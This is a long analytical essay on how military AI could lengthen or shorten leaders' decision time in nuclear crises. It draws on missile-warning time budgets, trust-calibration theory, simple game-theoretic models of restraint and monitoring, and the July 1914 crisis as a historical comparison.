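# Whether AI Would Lengthen or Shorten the Time Leaders Have to Decide in a Crisis

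## What decision time is and how AI could change it

Decision time is the time leaders have to deliberate in a crisis. It starts once officials have detected, assessed and reported a threat, and ends when leaders must give an order or lose the chance to. In the best-studied case, a nuclear missile attack on the United States, published estimates of the president's decision time range from two to twelve minutes. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks that support such decisions, from reading sensor data to drafting military options, and analysts disagree about whether this will give leaders more time or less.

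Those who expect AI to leave leaders less time often draw an analogy with 1914. That summer, the European powers had war plans that moved millions of men by railway timetable. On a common reading, each government felt it had to mobilize before its neighbors did, which left diplomats too little time. Many writers expect AI to have the same effect. They argue that if machines can find targets, plan strikes and pass orders in seconds, a state will worry that its rival won't pause to negotiate, and so will act before diplomacy can work. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), raises a similar concern about nuclear crises, that the pace of AI-driven warfare could shorten the time leaders have to decide and make overreaction more likely.

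The opposing claim is that the same speed could help leaders, because software that spots a threat sooner and checks an alarm faster would leave them more time to decide. It might also correct some of the false beliefs that states hold about each other and let leaders' staff test more options. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect warning systems to use AI to combine data from several kinds of sensor, with fewer false positives and quicker confirmation of real threats. Retired US general John Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, grants that better early warning could be stabilizing, but thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

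### Terms

A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders believe that war is a real possibility and that they have limited time to act. Escalation is a step that widens a conflict or makes it more violent. It is inadvertent when the side taking the step did not mean to cross the other's threshold. Misperception is a false belief about another state's intentions, capabilities or actions. Preemption means striking first because of a belief that an enemy attack is imminent, so a misperception can be enough to cause it.

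A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. States usually rely on submarines on patrol for this, because they are hard to find. Launch on warning is a posture that allows nuclear retaliation before the incoming weapons land. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry their nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems in the American version, on the ground, in the air and in space.

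A decision-support system is software that gathers information, makes predictions or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person. Its typical danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Shanahan expects this bias to be especially bad in a crisis, when time is short and information is ambiguous.

### The time budget

A simple sum shows where the minutes go:

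decision time = interval from first sign to effect − detection − assessment and briefing − time for an order to take effect

Take a missile fired from Russia at the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) has most of the figures. The flight lasts about 30 minutes. US sensors detect the missile within three minutes of launch, and the crews who watch them have three or four more to judge whether the warning is genuine and pass it up. The briefing of the president lasts a minute at most. For the last term, the launch-procedure specialist Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, estimated that up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. With the higher figure at each step:

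30 − 3 − (4 + 1) − 5 = 17 minutes

Every published estimate is lower than that. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the president would have at most 12 minutes, and probably much less. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under 10 minutes, and Blair wrote of six or less in some high-threat situations. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis gives the lowest of these estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, where he says the president would have two or three minutes at best.

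Much of the gap probably comes from steps that the sum leaves out. Senior commanders confer before they brief the president, and the Union of Concerned Scientists doesn't estimate how long that takes. Somebody has to find the president and connect a secure line. Ground radars, which use a different physical principle to check the satellites' report, detect the missiles only about ten minutes after launch (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). US missiles are also still vulnerable just after they leave their silos. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 report from the RAND research organization that put "about seven minutes" between a president's decision and the arrival of US missiles at high altitude. If commanders finish their assessment when the radar data arrive, at minute ten, and the order needs seven minutes, the sum becomes 30 − 10 − 1 − 7 = 12. That equals the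 Union of Concerned Scientists' ceiling, though the match may be a coincidence.

Suppose AI halves the assessment time. In the first calculation, it falls from four minutes to two, and the president has 19 minutes to decide instead of 17. The gain is modest, but this is an easy case. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in two past false alarms, American crews took eight minutes to sort through confusing data and lost their posts for it. A missile from a submarine near the coast may arrive in about 15 minutes. The table repeats the calculation with these figures, keeping detection, briefing and order time unchanged.

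| Case | Interval | Assessment | Decision time | Decision time if AI halves assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from Russia, clear data | 30 min | 4 min | 17 min | 19 min |
| Missile from Russia, confusing data | 30 min | 8 min | 13 min | 17 min |
| Submarine missile, clear data | 15 min | 4 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Submarine missile, confusing data | 15 min | 8 min | −2 min | 2 min |

A negative number means the deadline passes before anyone has briefed the president. The same software helps only a little in the first row, but in the last row the president would have no time to deliberate without it.

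Reading the satellite data faster saves no time if commanders insist on waiting for the radars, because the missiles have to come into radar range first. The software also saves the most time when the data are confusing, which is when people have the most reason to doubt it. Spending the saved minutes checking its answer may improve accuracy but leaves the crew with no extra time, while skipping the check saves the time but exposes the crew to automation bias.

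### What sets the interval

The sum takes the interval as given, but different things can fix it, and AI bears on each of them differently.

In the missile example, flight time depends on distance and trajectory, which software alone cannot change. But AI might provide earlier warning by detecting preparations for an attack before launch. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress had required, recommends better warning of this kind. Earlier signs are weaker, however, and Blair noted that starting the procedure sooner means starting it with less certainty about the threat. By his account, even the closest calls of the Cold War never reached the president, but in the decade or so before he wrote, presidents had several times received notice of ambiguous threats.

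A state's own plans can also set the deadline, as the timetables are supposed to have done in July 1914. An American president has to decide within thirty minutes only if the United States wants to fire its silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. Its submarines can wait for months. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that this "use or lose" pressure arises only in a massive attack on the nuclear forces, not from a lone missile. Brown and Lewis conclude in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that a president who wants more time can order the military to plan on waiting days or longer before any retaliation. Analysts disagree about how far the existing plans bind anyone. Chambers and colleagues say that the United States keeps the option of launching on warning without relying on it, while Blair said that exercises still pushed the president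 to decide at once.

AI could change how safe such plans seem without changing the plans themselves. If AI-assisted surveillance could reliably find a state's submarines and mobile launchers, that state would trust its second-strike capability less and have more reason to fire early. Shanahan counts this among the most destabilizing possibilities. SIPRI expects the key second-strike forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, so the more immediate risk for those states may be that their leaders believe these forces are vulnerable.

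In other cases, how long leaders have to decide depends on how fast the opponent acts. Chambers and colleagues consider a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon. The United States would feel pressure to respond within hours or a few days, before the enemy struck again or reinforced the ground it had taken. AI that helps the enemy move faster would shorten that time. In a hypothetical case, a government has 24 hours before the enemy consolidates its gains and needs 12 of them for assessment and planning, leaving 12 to deliberate. If AI cuts assessment and planning to six hours, leaders have 18 to deliberate. But if the enemy also uses AI and consolidates in 16 hours, they have only 10, two fewer than if neither side had AI.

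Public pressure is the least strict of these limits. Unlike an incoming missile, it sets no fixed deadline, and a leader can refuse to be hurried by it. Chambers and colleagues list wavering support at home and among allies as a source of urgency, and note that an adversary could use propaganda to weaken that support further. Shanahan warns of fabricated audio or video of leaders and of disinformation that language models tailor to its targets. Either could make a government feel that it must respond by the evening news.

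### More time, better use of time, and fewer false beliefs

People who say that AI will help leaders in a crisis may mean that it will give leaders more time to decide, increasing the sum above. They may also mean that leaders will do more in the same time, or hold fewer false beliefs about the other side. People tend to conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

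The American military mostly talks about using time better. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes an example from Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. When a president asks how to carry out some aim, Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. In a crisis that lasts for days, this would also save some hours. In a missile attack it would save none, because an answer that took two hours would come too late to use, but it could give the president options beyond the prepared list of strikes. Knight-Boyle reports that planners can already improvise a small strike fairly quickly, but could not plan a large new one in the time a crisis allows.

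A fast assessment can still be wrong. Suppose the software in the first row of the table confirms an attack that is not happening. The president then has 19 minutes instead of 17, but may spend all of them choosing how to retaliate against a country that has not attacked. Chambers and colleagues treat relieving time pressure as only a means to better decisions, and point out that bad assumptions, groupthink and too much information can also cause miscalculation.

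SIPRI distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from guesses about what another government intends. AI may do very well at the first and fail at the second, where there is much less to observe. The case for using AI to correct misperceptions is therefore stronger when the question is "is that a missile?" than when it is "do they mean to attack us?", and much of crisis diplomacy depends on the second question.

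### Why slower is not always safer

Chambers and colleagues argue that added delay can also be harmful. A president can miscalculate by acting on a false warning, but also by deciding too late, for instance by waiting for certainty while an enemy prepares further nuclear strikes that an earlier decision might have prevented. They add that an enemy that expects its opponents to freeze may be more willing to use a nuclear weapon in the first place. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes the debate as a trade-off between the risk of deliberate nuclear use and the risk of accidental use, where measures to reduce one can increase the other.

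Reformers have proposed building delay into the weapons themselves, by storing warheads apart from their missiles or covering silos with earth, so that nobody could launch quickly. In a worsening crisis, however, each side might start to undo these measures, and each would then have a reason to attack before the other finished. Brown and Lewis take this risk seriously enough to prefer changes in presidential guidance to changes in hardware. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants silo-based missiles taken off alert, answers that the United States would also give up its plans for rapid launch, and so would not return the missiles to high alert in a crisis. That would prevent a race to restore the weapons only if the government kept to the policy when it was most afraid, and if its rival believed that it would.

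## Theory: why AI might give leaders more time, and why it might not

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, explains how AI could give leaders more time. Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, but software that recognized a launch sooner would give leaders some of that time back. Horowitz uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is quick, intuitive judgment, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate reasoning. People rely more on System 1 under time pressure. A leader with time for System 2 would feel less pressure to answer a false warning with a preemptive strike.

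Every step of this argument can fail. Faster detection could save at most the three minutes that US satellites now need, so any larger gain would have to come from faster assessment. Nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks. Horowitz thinks this makes flaws more likely, and adds that an adversary might hack or deceive the system.

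Lindsay (2023) argues more broadly in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI does well where data are plentiful, training opportunities are frequent and everyone obeys the law, and that war offers little of this. The argument seems weaker for missile warning than for battlefields, because the same sensors monitor the same regions every day, and missile tests and space launches provide real examples. It applies fully to judging a rival's intentions.

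Horowitz sets the argument that AI could give leaders more time beside several reasons to expect the opposite, and says there is too little evidence to choose between them. He asks when each side is likely to be right, and says this depends on how far people trust the software and how safe they believe their nuclear forces to be.

### Too much trust, too little trust, and calibration

In the first of the three stages in Horowitz's model, people expect more from a new technology than it can do. He calls this the automation bias period and thinks it is the most dangerous of the three for nuclear stability. A warning crew that trusts the software too much might pass on a false alarm without checking it.

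People then become disappointed, often after accidents, while the technology keeps improving. In this trust gap period, they trust the software less than it deserves. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. Similarly, a missile-warning crew might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

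In the calibrated period, people have enough experience to know what the technology can and cannot do. They are then least likely to act on its errors or to ignore it when it is right.

Horowitz presents the model as a simplification. Some technologies never go through a period of hype, and a serious accident can set adoption back. Training can help individuals calibrate their trust early. He also suggests that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

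A harder problem is that people need feedback to learn how far to trust software. Drivers learn when to doubt a navigation app because they often see it go wrong. A warning crew may serve for years without seeing how its software handles a convincing false attack, and nobody can test it against a real attack. The software may also change faster than its users can learn its faults. Horowitz thinks rapid progress could reduce the danger by making accidents rarer. He thinks the risk is greatest when a system is good enough to create enthusiasm but still has serious flaws.

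### Why secure forces matter so much

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability largely determines which uses of AI it will risk. A government that is sure it could retaliate after an attack has little reason to accept software that is fast but unreliable, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war might accept a much higher chance of error.

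He thinks this may be one reason senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia, which sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. By the same logic, North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting. Autocratic governments have another motive, because automation reduces the number of officers who could refuse an order.

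If Horowitz is right, AI may bring the least benefit to the states that would use it most safely. A state with secure forces can wait out a doubtful warning even without AI. A state with vulnerable forces would gain the most from extra minutes, but it is also the most likely to get them by dangerous means, such as taking people out of the warning process.

### Mapping the ways a crisis could escalate

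Some strategists place more hope in AI as a planning tool. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defense institute RUSI, Leo Keay, who studies American nuclear strategy, argues that AI should map the ways a war might escalate rather than predict which one it will take. He imagines groups of specialized models, with one estimating military effects, another modeling how the adversary sees events and another looking for ways to end the war. He thinks such a system could examine millions of scenarios, while human staffs examine a handful.

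Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants AI to do something closer to prediction. In his hypothetical example, American planners ask how China would react if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2% of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several, and people would still decide.

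Nobody could check the 10% figure the way weather forecasters check theirs, by comparing thousands of forecasts with what happened, because there has been no war of this kind. This objection is less damaging to the case for mapping, because planners who had considered only conventional retaliation could learn from a plausible route to a nuclear strike even if they had no idea how likely it was.

Mapping scenarios in peacetime may give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, because their staffs will have less left to work out. If staffs start mapping during the crisis, someone has to read the results as the deadline approaches.

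### When the opponent speeds up too

A rival with the same technology can force leaders to decide sooner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect an AI race to add to this pressure by hastening the automation of warfare (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Horowitz describes how the pressure could spread from conventional to nuclear forces. If AI makes conventional war much faster, a government may fear that it will lose before it can make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It may then adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to fire them.

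He replies that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and for decisions under time pressure, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He concedes that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because a conventional attack on those networks could also put the nuclear forces at risk.

In a simple game, AI saves each of two states a few minutes in a crisis. Each state can *wait*, using the minutes to deliberate, or *rush*, using them to act sooner, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better. If both wait, each gets 10. If both rush, each gets 3, because neither has checked its alarms properly. If one waits and the other rushes, the payoffs depend on how vulnerable their nuclear forces are.

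| Nuclear forces | Payoff for rushing while the other waits | Payoff for waiting while the other rushes | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 6 | 4 | None |
| Partly vulnerable | 8 | 0 | 60% |
| Highly vulnerable | 12 | −5 | No level is enough |

When forces are secure, a state does better by waiting, whatever the other state does. It gets 10 rather than 6 if the other waits, and 4 rather than 3 if the other rushes. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, even if the states don't trust each other.

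With partly vulnerable forces, each state wants to match the other. Waiting is better if the other waits (10 against 8), but rushing is better if the other rushes (3 against 0). Both waiting is stable, in the sense that neither state gains by changing its choice alone, but so is both rushing. If *p* is the probability that the other state will wait, then waiting is the better choice when

10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) ≥ 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.6.

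A government that puts the chance at 70% will wait, and one that puts it at 50% will rush. In this case, a misperception can cause a rush even though both governments would rather wait.

When forces are highly vulnerable, each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get a payoff of 3, although each would get 10 if both waited. A hotline or a better reading of the rival's intentions would not help, because a state that was certain its rival would wait would still do better by rushing.

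The game leaves out a great deal, including allies, accidents and quarrels within governments. But it shows why leaders won't necessarily rush just because both sides can act faster. Speed is most dangerous when acting first would save a state's forces or destroy its rival's. Leaders act on the payoffs they expect, so two states with secure forces could still rush if each wrongly thought its own forces were vulnerable.

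### Sensors that verify and sensors that target

Surveillance that could calm a crisis might also make nuclear forces more vulnerable. A government that fears an attack wants to know whether its rival's mobile missile launchers have left their bases. AI could help it find out by combining satellite images, drone video and other data. If the launchers have not moved, the government can relax, but it could also use the same system to target them.

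Shanahan's concern that AI could find second-strike forces predates today's models, and the World Economic Forum (2018) published a similar warning from RAND. Horowitz describes how drones might follow launchers on land and sensors might listen for submarines in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

He is not convinced that it would succeed. An attacker would have to find every launcher at once, send the locations to its own weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Finding submarines would require a huge number of sensors, with better batteries and electronics as well as better AI, and underwater communication is difficult. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon takes a similar view. He expects countermeasures to defeat such tracking even if the attacker had AI far beyond human ability. But like SIPRI, Rendall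 and colleagues warn that a mistaken fear of a first strike could itself be dangerous.

Verification and targeting also need different information. An hour-old image may be good enough to count launchers in the field, but of little use for hitting them if they have moved since. A system that released only old or blurred images might therefore reassure a rival without helping it to attack, but an intelligence agency that collects its own images has no reason to accept such limits.

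The partly vulnerable case in the game can show the trade-off. Let *a* be what a state gains by waiting instead of rushing when the other waits, and *b* what it loses by waiting when the other rushes. The confidence it needs in order to wait is

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose better verification catches more false alarms, so the payoff when both states wait rises from 10 to 12. Suppose also that when one state rushes and the other waits, better tracking raises the rushing state's payoff from 8 to 9 and lowers the other's from 0 to −3.

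| What the new sensors can do | *a* | *b* | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new sensors | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Verify only | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| Target only | 1 | 6 | 86% |
| Both | 3 | 6 | 67% |

With these numbers, sensors that do both make restraint slightly harder. But if tracking lowered the payoff of the waiting state only to −1, the confidence needed would be 57%, a little less than without the sensors. Since such a small change reverses the result, theory alone cannot show which effect is larger.

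Arms control has long faced the same difficulty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that might secretly arm and another that might monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a dangerous military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, there is no deal, even if both states would be better off with one.

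Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this account. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which states could monitor by spying. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they examined make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

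AI might make more agreements possible by letting states verify them without sending inspectors. But it would also weaken a choice central to Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the arming state decides whether to open itself to extra monitoring. If a rival can use AI to gather the same information from satellites and drones, the state becomes more exposed without having agreed to it or received anything in return.

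### Wars that better information would not prevent

Even perfect sensors would not remove some causes of war. Fearon's widely used theory holds that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gives three reasons why they may fail to reach it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies this theory to a period of rapid progress in AI.

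Better information mainly helps with Fearon's first reason, and AI may not improve information overall. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so each side might go to war expecting to win.

Commitment problems are harder, because they can arise even when both governments know all the facts. Suppose both know that one of them will have a working missile defense in two years. That government promises not to exploit the advantage, but nothing will force it to keep its promise once the defense is ready. The other government may decide to fight while it still can. More accurate intelligence would only make it surer of the danger, and it would have no more reason to believe the promise if it had longer to deliberate.

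Coe and Vaynman offer a partial answer. Monitoring can make a promise believable if cheating is likely to come to light and the cheater then loses something valuable. Their model concerns arming, but the same logic applies to the game's highly vulnerable case if the two states face each other repeatedly. Suppose that they promise to keep plans that allow time for deliberation, and that each could secretly prepare to rush instead. If one catches the other, both rush from then on, and each gets 3 per round instead of 10. Suppose also that a state values all future rounds together as much as the present one. Getting caught then costs it 7, and it will keep its promise if

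gain from cheating once ≤ chance of getting caught × 7.

More intensive monitoring is more likely to catch a cheater, but it also reveals more targets, which increases the gain from a surprise rush.

| Monitoring | Chance of getting caught | Payoff for a surprise rush | Gain from cheating | Expected loss | Does restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 12 | 2 | 1.4 | No |
| Moderate | 50% | 13 | 3 | 3.5 | Yes |
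| Intensive | 80% | 16 | 6 | 5.6 | No |

Light monitoring fails because a cheater will probably get away with it, and intensive monitoring fails because it makes a surprise attack too attractive. If the targeting advantage rose faster, even moderate monitoring would fail. Moderate monitoring also works only for plans and deployments that states choose before a crisis, because the victim of a successful disarming strike cannot punish the attacker in the next round.

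States sometimes accept intrusive monitoring. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that when political change in a rival state, such as a new leader, creates uncertainty, governments that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. Rendall and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that very advanced AI could let states make binding commitments, which they note could help coercion as well as cooperation. A state that could bind itself to keep a peace treaty could presumably also bind itself to carry out a threat.

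Leaders may also create danger on purpose. The strategist Thomas Schelling described brinkmanship as deliberately raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls, in the hope that the other side will back down first. Leaders who do this already understand the danger, so an accurate warning would not correct any mistake. Extra time might even encourage them to take further risks if each side believed it could still step back later. But brinkmanship is safer when leaders have time to notice that they have gone too far, so extra time would help those who already want a way out, though it would not persuade the others to look for one.

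### Too much information, and false information

The argument so far assumes that leaders can absorb what AI tells them. Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Lin, who works on security policy, doubt this in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). They argue that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them, and that even accurate information can mislead. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects that mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

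Slovic and Lin also doubt that accurate facts produce sound judgment. They describe a survey experiment in which researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults about a hypothetical ground war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States could win conventionally or end the war sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. 31.6% of participants preferred the strike to continuing the ground war when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6% still preferred it when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin use the term "psychic numbing" for this failure of concern to grow with the number of victims.

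When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. If AI gives leaders more options, as some hope, the added options can change which choice seems reasonable without adding any new facts about the war. The participants were members of the public with no AI system and no responsibility for the outcome, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but doesn't measure how strongly it would affect a president.

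Generated scenarios could distort judgment in a similar way. If a model runs a crisis a million times, an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance will appear about a thousand times. A staff that reads a few dozen vivid accounts of it may start to plan as though it were likely. Writers on war have paid more attention to crises that escalated than to those that faded, so models trained on their work may generate escalation too often. If one government raises its alert level because of such scenarios, its rival may treat the alert as evidence of hostile plans and raise its own. Agreement among several models would provide little reassurance, since they may have been trained on the same texts.

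False information can have the same effect more directly. The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began to plan a response. The United States nearly attacked the ship, according to CNN's sources as summarized in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026). A false report like this uses up decision time twice, because leaders must respond to the apparent threat while somebody works out whether it exists.

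AI can also filter information. A system that removed duplicates, flagged doubtful images and passed on only the few reports that mattered would leave leaders more time to think. Horowitz's argument depends on something like this, since he expects faster recognition of a launch to ease the mental load on leaders. The survey also gives some support for presenting information carefully, because comparing 100,000 deaths directly with 2 million made participants far more sensitive to the difference.

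But a filter also leaves things out, and a leader with six minutes cannot check what they were. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, fear that leaders will defer to AI systems too readily, because fluent text makes people think a language model has weighed the evidence as a careful adviser would. They also suspect that some leaders would welcome the chance to hold the machine responsible for a decision to go to war. A filter can save time safely only if somebody has tested it before the crisis on cases in which the important report was easy to miss.

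## What used up the time in July 1914

The July Crisis lasted 37 days. It began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and ended on 4 August, when Britain went to war with Germany. Austria-Hungary spent the first 25 days deciding what to demand of Serbia. The rush that the 1914 analogy refers to took up little more than the last week.

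The historian Francis Gavin recounts in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that the assassin's group had help from senior Serbian officials. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, wanted to crush Serbia, but the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, wanted to avoid a war. Germany promised its support on 5 and 6 July. Tisza gave way on 14 July, and on 19 July the ministers in Vienna approved the text of an ultimatum. They held it back until the French president had finished a state visit to Russia, so that the two allies could not plan a response face to face.

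Austria-Hungary's envoy delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours. The other powers received copies the next morning, which left them less than a day and a half. Austria-Hungary refused Russia's request for an extension. Serbia accepted most of the demands minutes before the deadline, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations that evening. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed a conference of ambassadors on 26 July. Germany turned it down the next day, and on 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

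On 29 July the tsar, Nicholas II, approved general mobilization, canceled it that evening after a telegram from the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, and approved it again the following afternoon. Germany sent ultimatums to Russia and France on 31 July. It declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and it invaded Belgium on 4 August. Britain entered the war that night.

### Deadlines from cabinets and deadlines from war plans

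Five ultimatums set the pace of the crisis.

| Ultimatum | Time allowed | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary to Serbia, 23 July | 48 hours | Vienna's choice |
| Germany to Russia, 31 July | 12 hours | German war plan |
| Germany to France, 31 July | 18 hours | German war plan |
| Germany to Belgium, 2 August | 12 hours | German war plan |
| Britain to Germany, 4 August | About 5 hours | London's choice, with German troops already in Belgium |

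Germany planned to march through Belgium and defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing, so every day of Russian mobilization left Germany less time to do so. Russia had no ready plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, so its generals pressed the tsar to mobilize against Germany as well.

No military plan required Austria-Hungary to limit Serbia to 48 hours to answer its ultimatum. Conrad, the chief of staff, had told the foreign minister that the army could not attack Serbia until about 12 August. The government declared war two weeks before that, partly to forestall mediation. Faster analysis in London or St Petersburg would not have helped much, because Vienna wanted a deadline too short for mediators and could have set one of 24 hours if they had been able to work twice as fast.

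The German deadlines look more like the missile case, though the advantage they protected existed only because of how Germany meant to fight.

### What leaders wrote about time

In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti tried to measure the pressure on leaders in the last days of the crisis. He used published government documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders recorded where leaders treated time as a factor in a decision, and where they described a course of action as open or closed to some country. The coders' agreement was high, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Holsti measured stress by the hostility that leaders perceived in other states, and compared the documents up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August.

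For the main statistical tests, he divided the crisis into twelve periods with about the same volume of documents in each. To test time pressure, he ranked the periods by how often leaders mentioned time, then counted how often a period from the last week ranked below an earlier one. A count of zero would mean every period from the last week ranked above every earlier one.

Holsti found that as the crisis worsened, leaders mentioned time more often and became more concerned with the immediate future than with the distant one. They also saw fewer alternatives for their own countries and more for their enemies. The volume of messages rose too. Holsti divided the crisis into periods with about the same number of documents in each, and the last periods were much shorter, so officials were writing more per day. He did not establish how many messages are too many, so his study is better evidence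 that message traffic increased than that it overloaded officials.

Holsti's finding about alternatives shows up clearly in what Grey and the Kaiser wrote. Grey thought mediation could begin as soon as Germany chose to "press the button", while the Kaiser thought a serious word from Britain to Russia and France would calm things at once. Each believed the other could stop the war. Leaders may say they have no choice in order to shift the blame, but he found the same pattern in the most private papers, including notes the Kaiser wrote in the margins of dispatches.

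Tierney's *The Iron Dice* (2024), a study of fatalism among leaders close to war, finds that autocrats are especially prone to it when they face a disaster of their own making. That would fit the Kaiser, who denied to the tsar on 31 July that he would bear any responsibility for what was coming.

Holsti later compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) reports that Holsti again found strong evidence that leaders under stress focus more on time, and that he concluded time pressure was probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis". But the missile crisis ended peacefully, so time pressure can't be enough to cause a war.

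The 1914 result is also hard to interpret. Leaders may have mentioned time more often in the last week simply because the deadlines were closer. Holsti's counts cannot distinguish a leader who feels hurried from one who correctly notices that he has twelve hours left. A calmer adviser or a clearer briefing might help a leader who feels hurried, but one who is actually short of time needs a later deadline.

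Other research gives some reason to think that hurry itself does harm. In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, George (1986) writes that research generally finds that moderate stress improves performance and high stress impairs it, though he warns that most of the laboratory subjects were students doing simple tasks. He also says that people often react defensively at first but recover if they have time. For example, when President Truman learned that China had entered the Korean War, he blamed his Republican opponents before settling down to deal with it. In a survey experiment in *Shooting From the Hip*, American adults chose more forceful responses when they had to decide quickly.

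### The telegraph and the officials who used it

By 1914 a government could reach any European capital by telegraph within hours. The historian Stephen Kern argues that the telegraph contributed to diplomacy's failure that summer, through crossed messages, delays and surprises. For example, the first telegrams between the kaiser and the tsar crossed on the night of 28–29 July, so neither man was answering the other.

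Some of the worst delays had little to do with the speed of the telegraph. Serbia handed over its reply on the evening of 25 July, but the Kaiser did not read it until the morning of 28 July. He then wrote that "every reason for war drops away" and proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and stop there. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, waited until that evening to pass on the proposal, and left out the Kaiser's opinion that war was no longer necessary.

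A faster system might have mattered here. Software that translated and summarized the Serbian reply could have put it in front of the Kaiser on 26 July, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war. He might then have restrained his ally while that was still easy. But his officials would have had to let the summary through and send on his answer promptly and in full.

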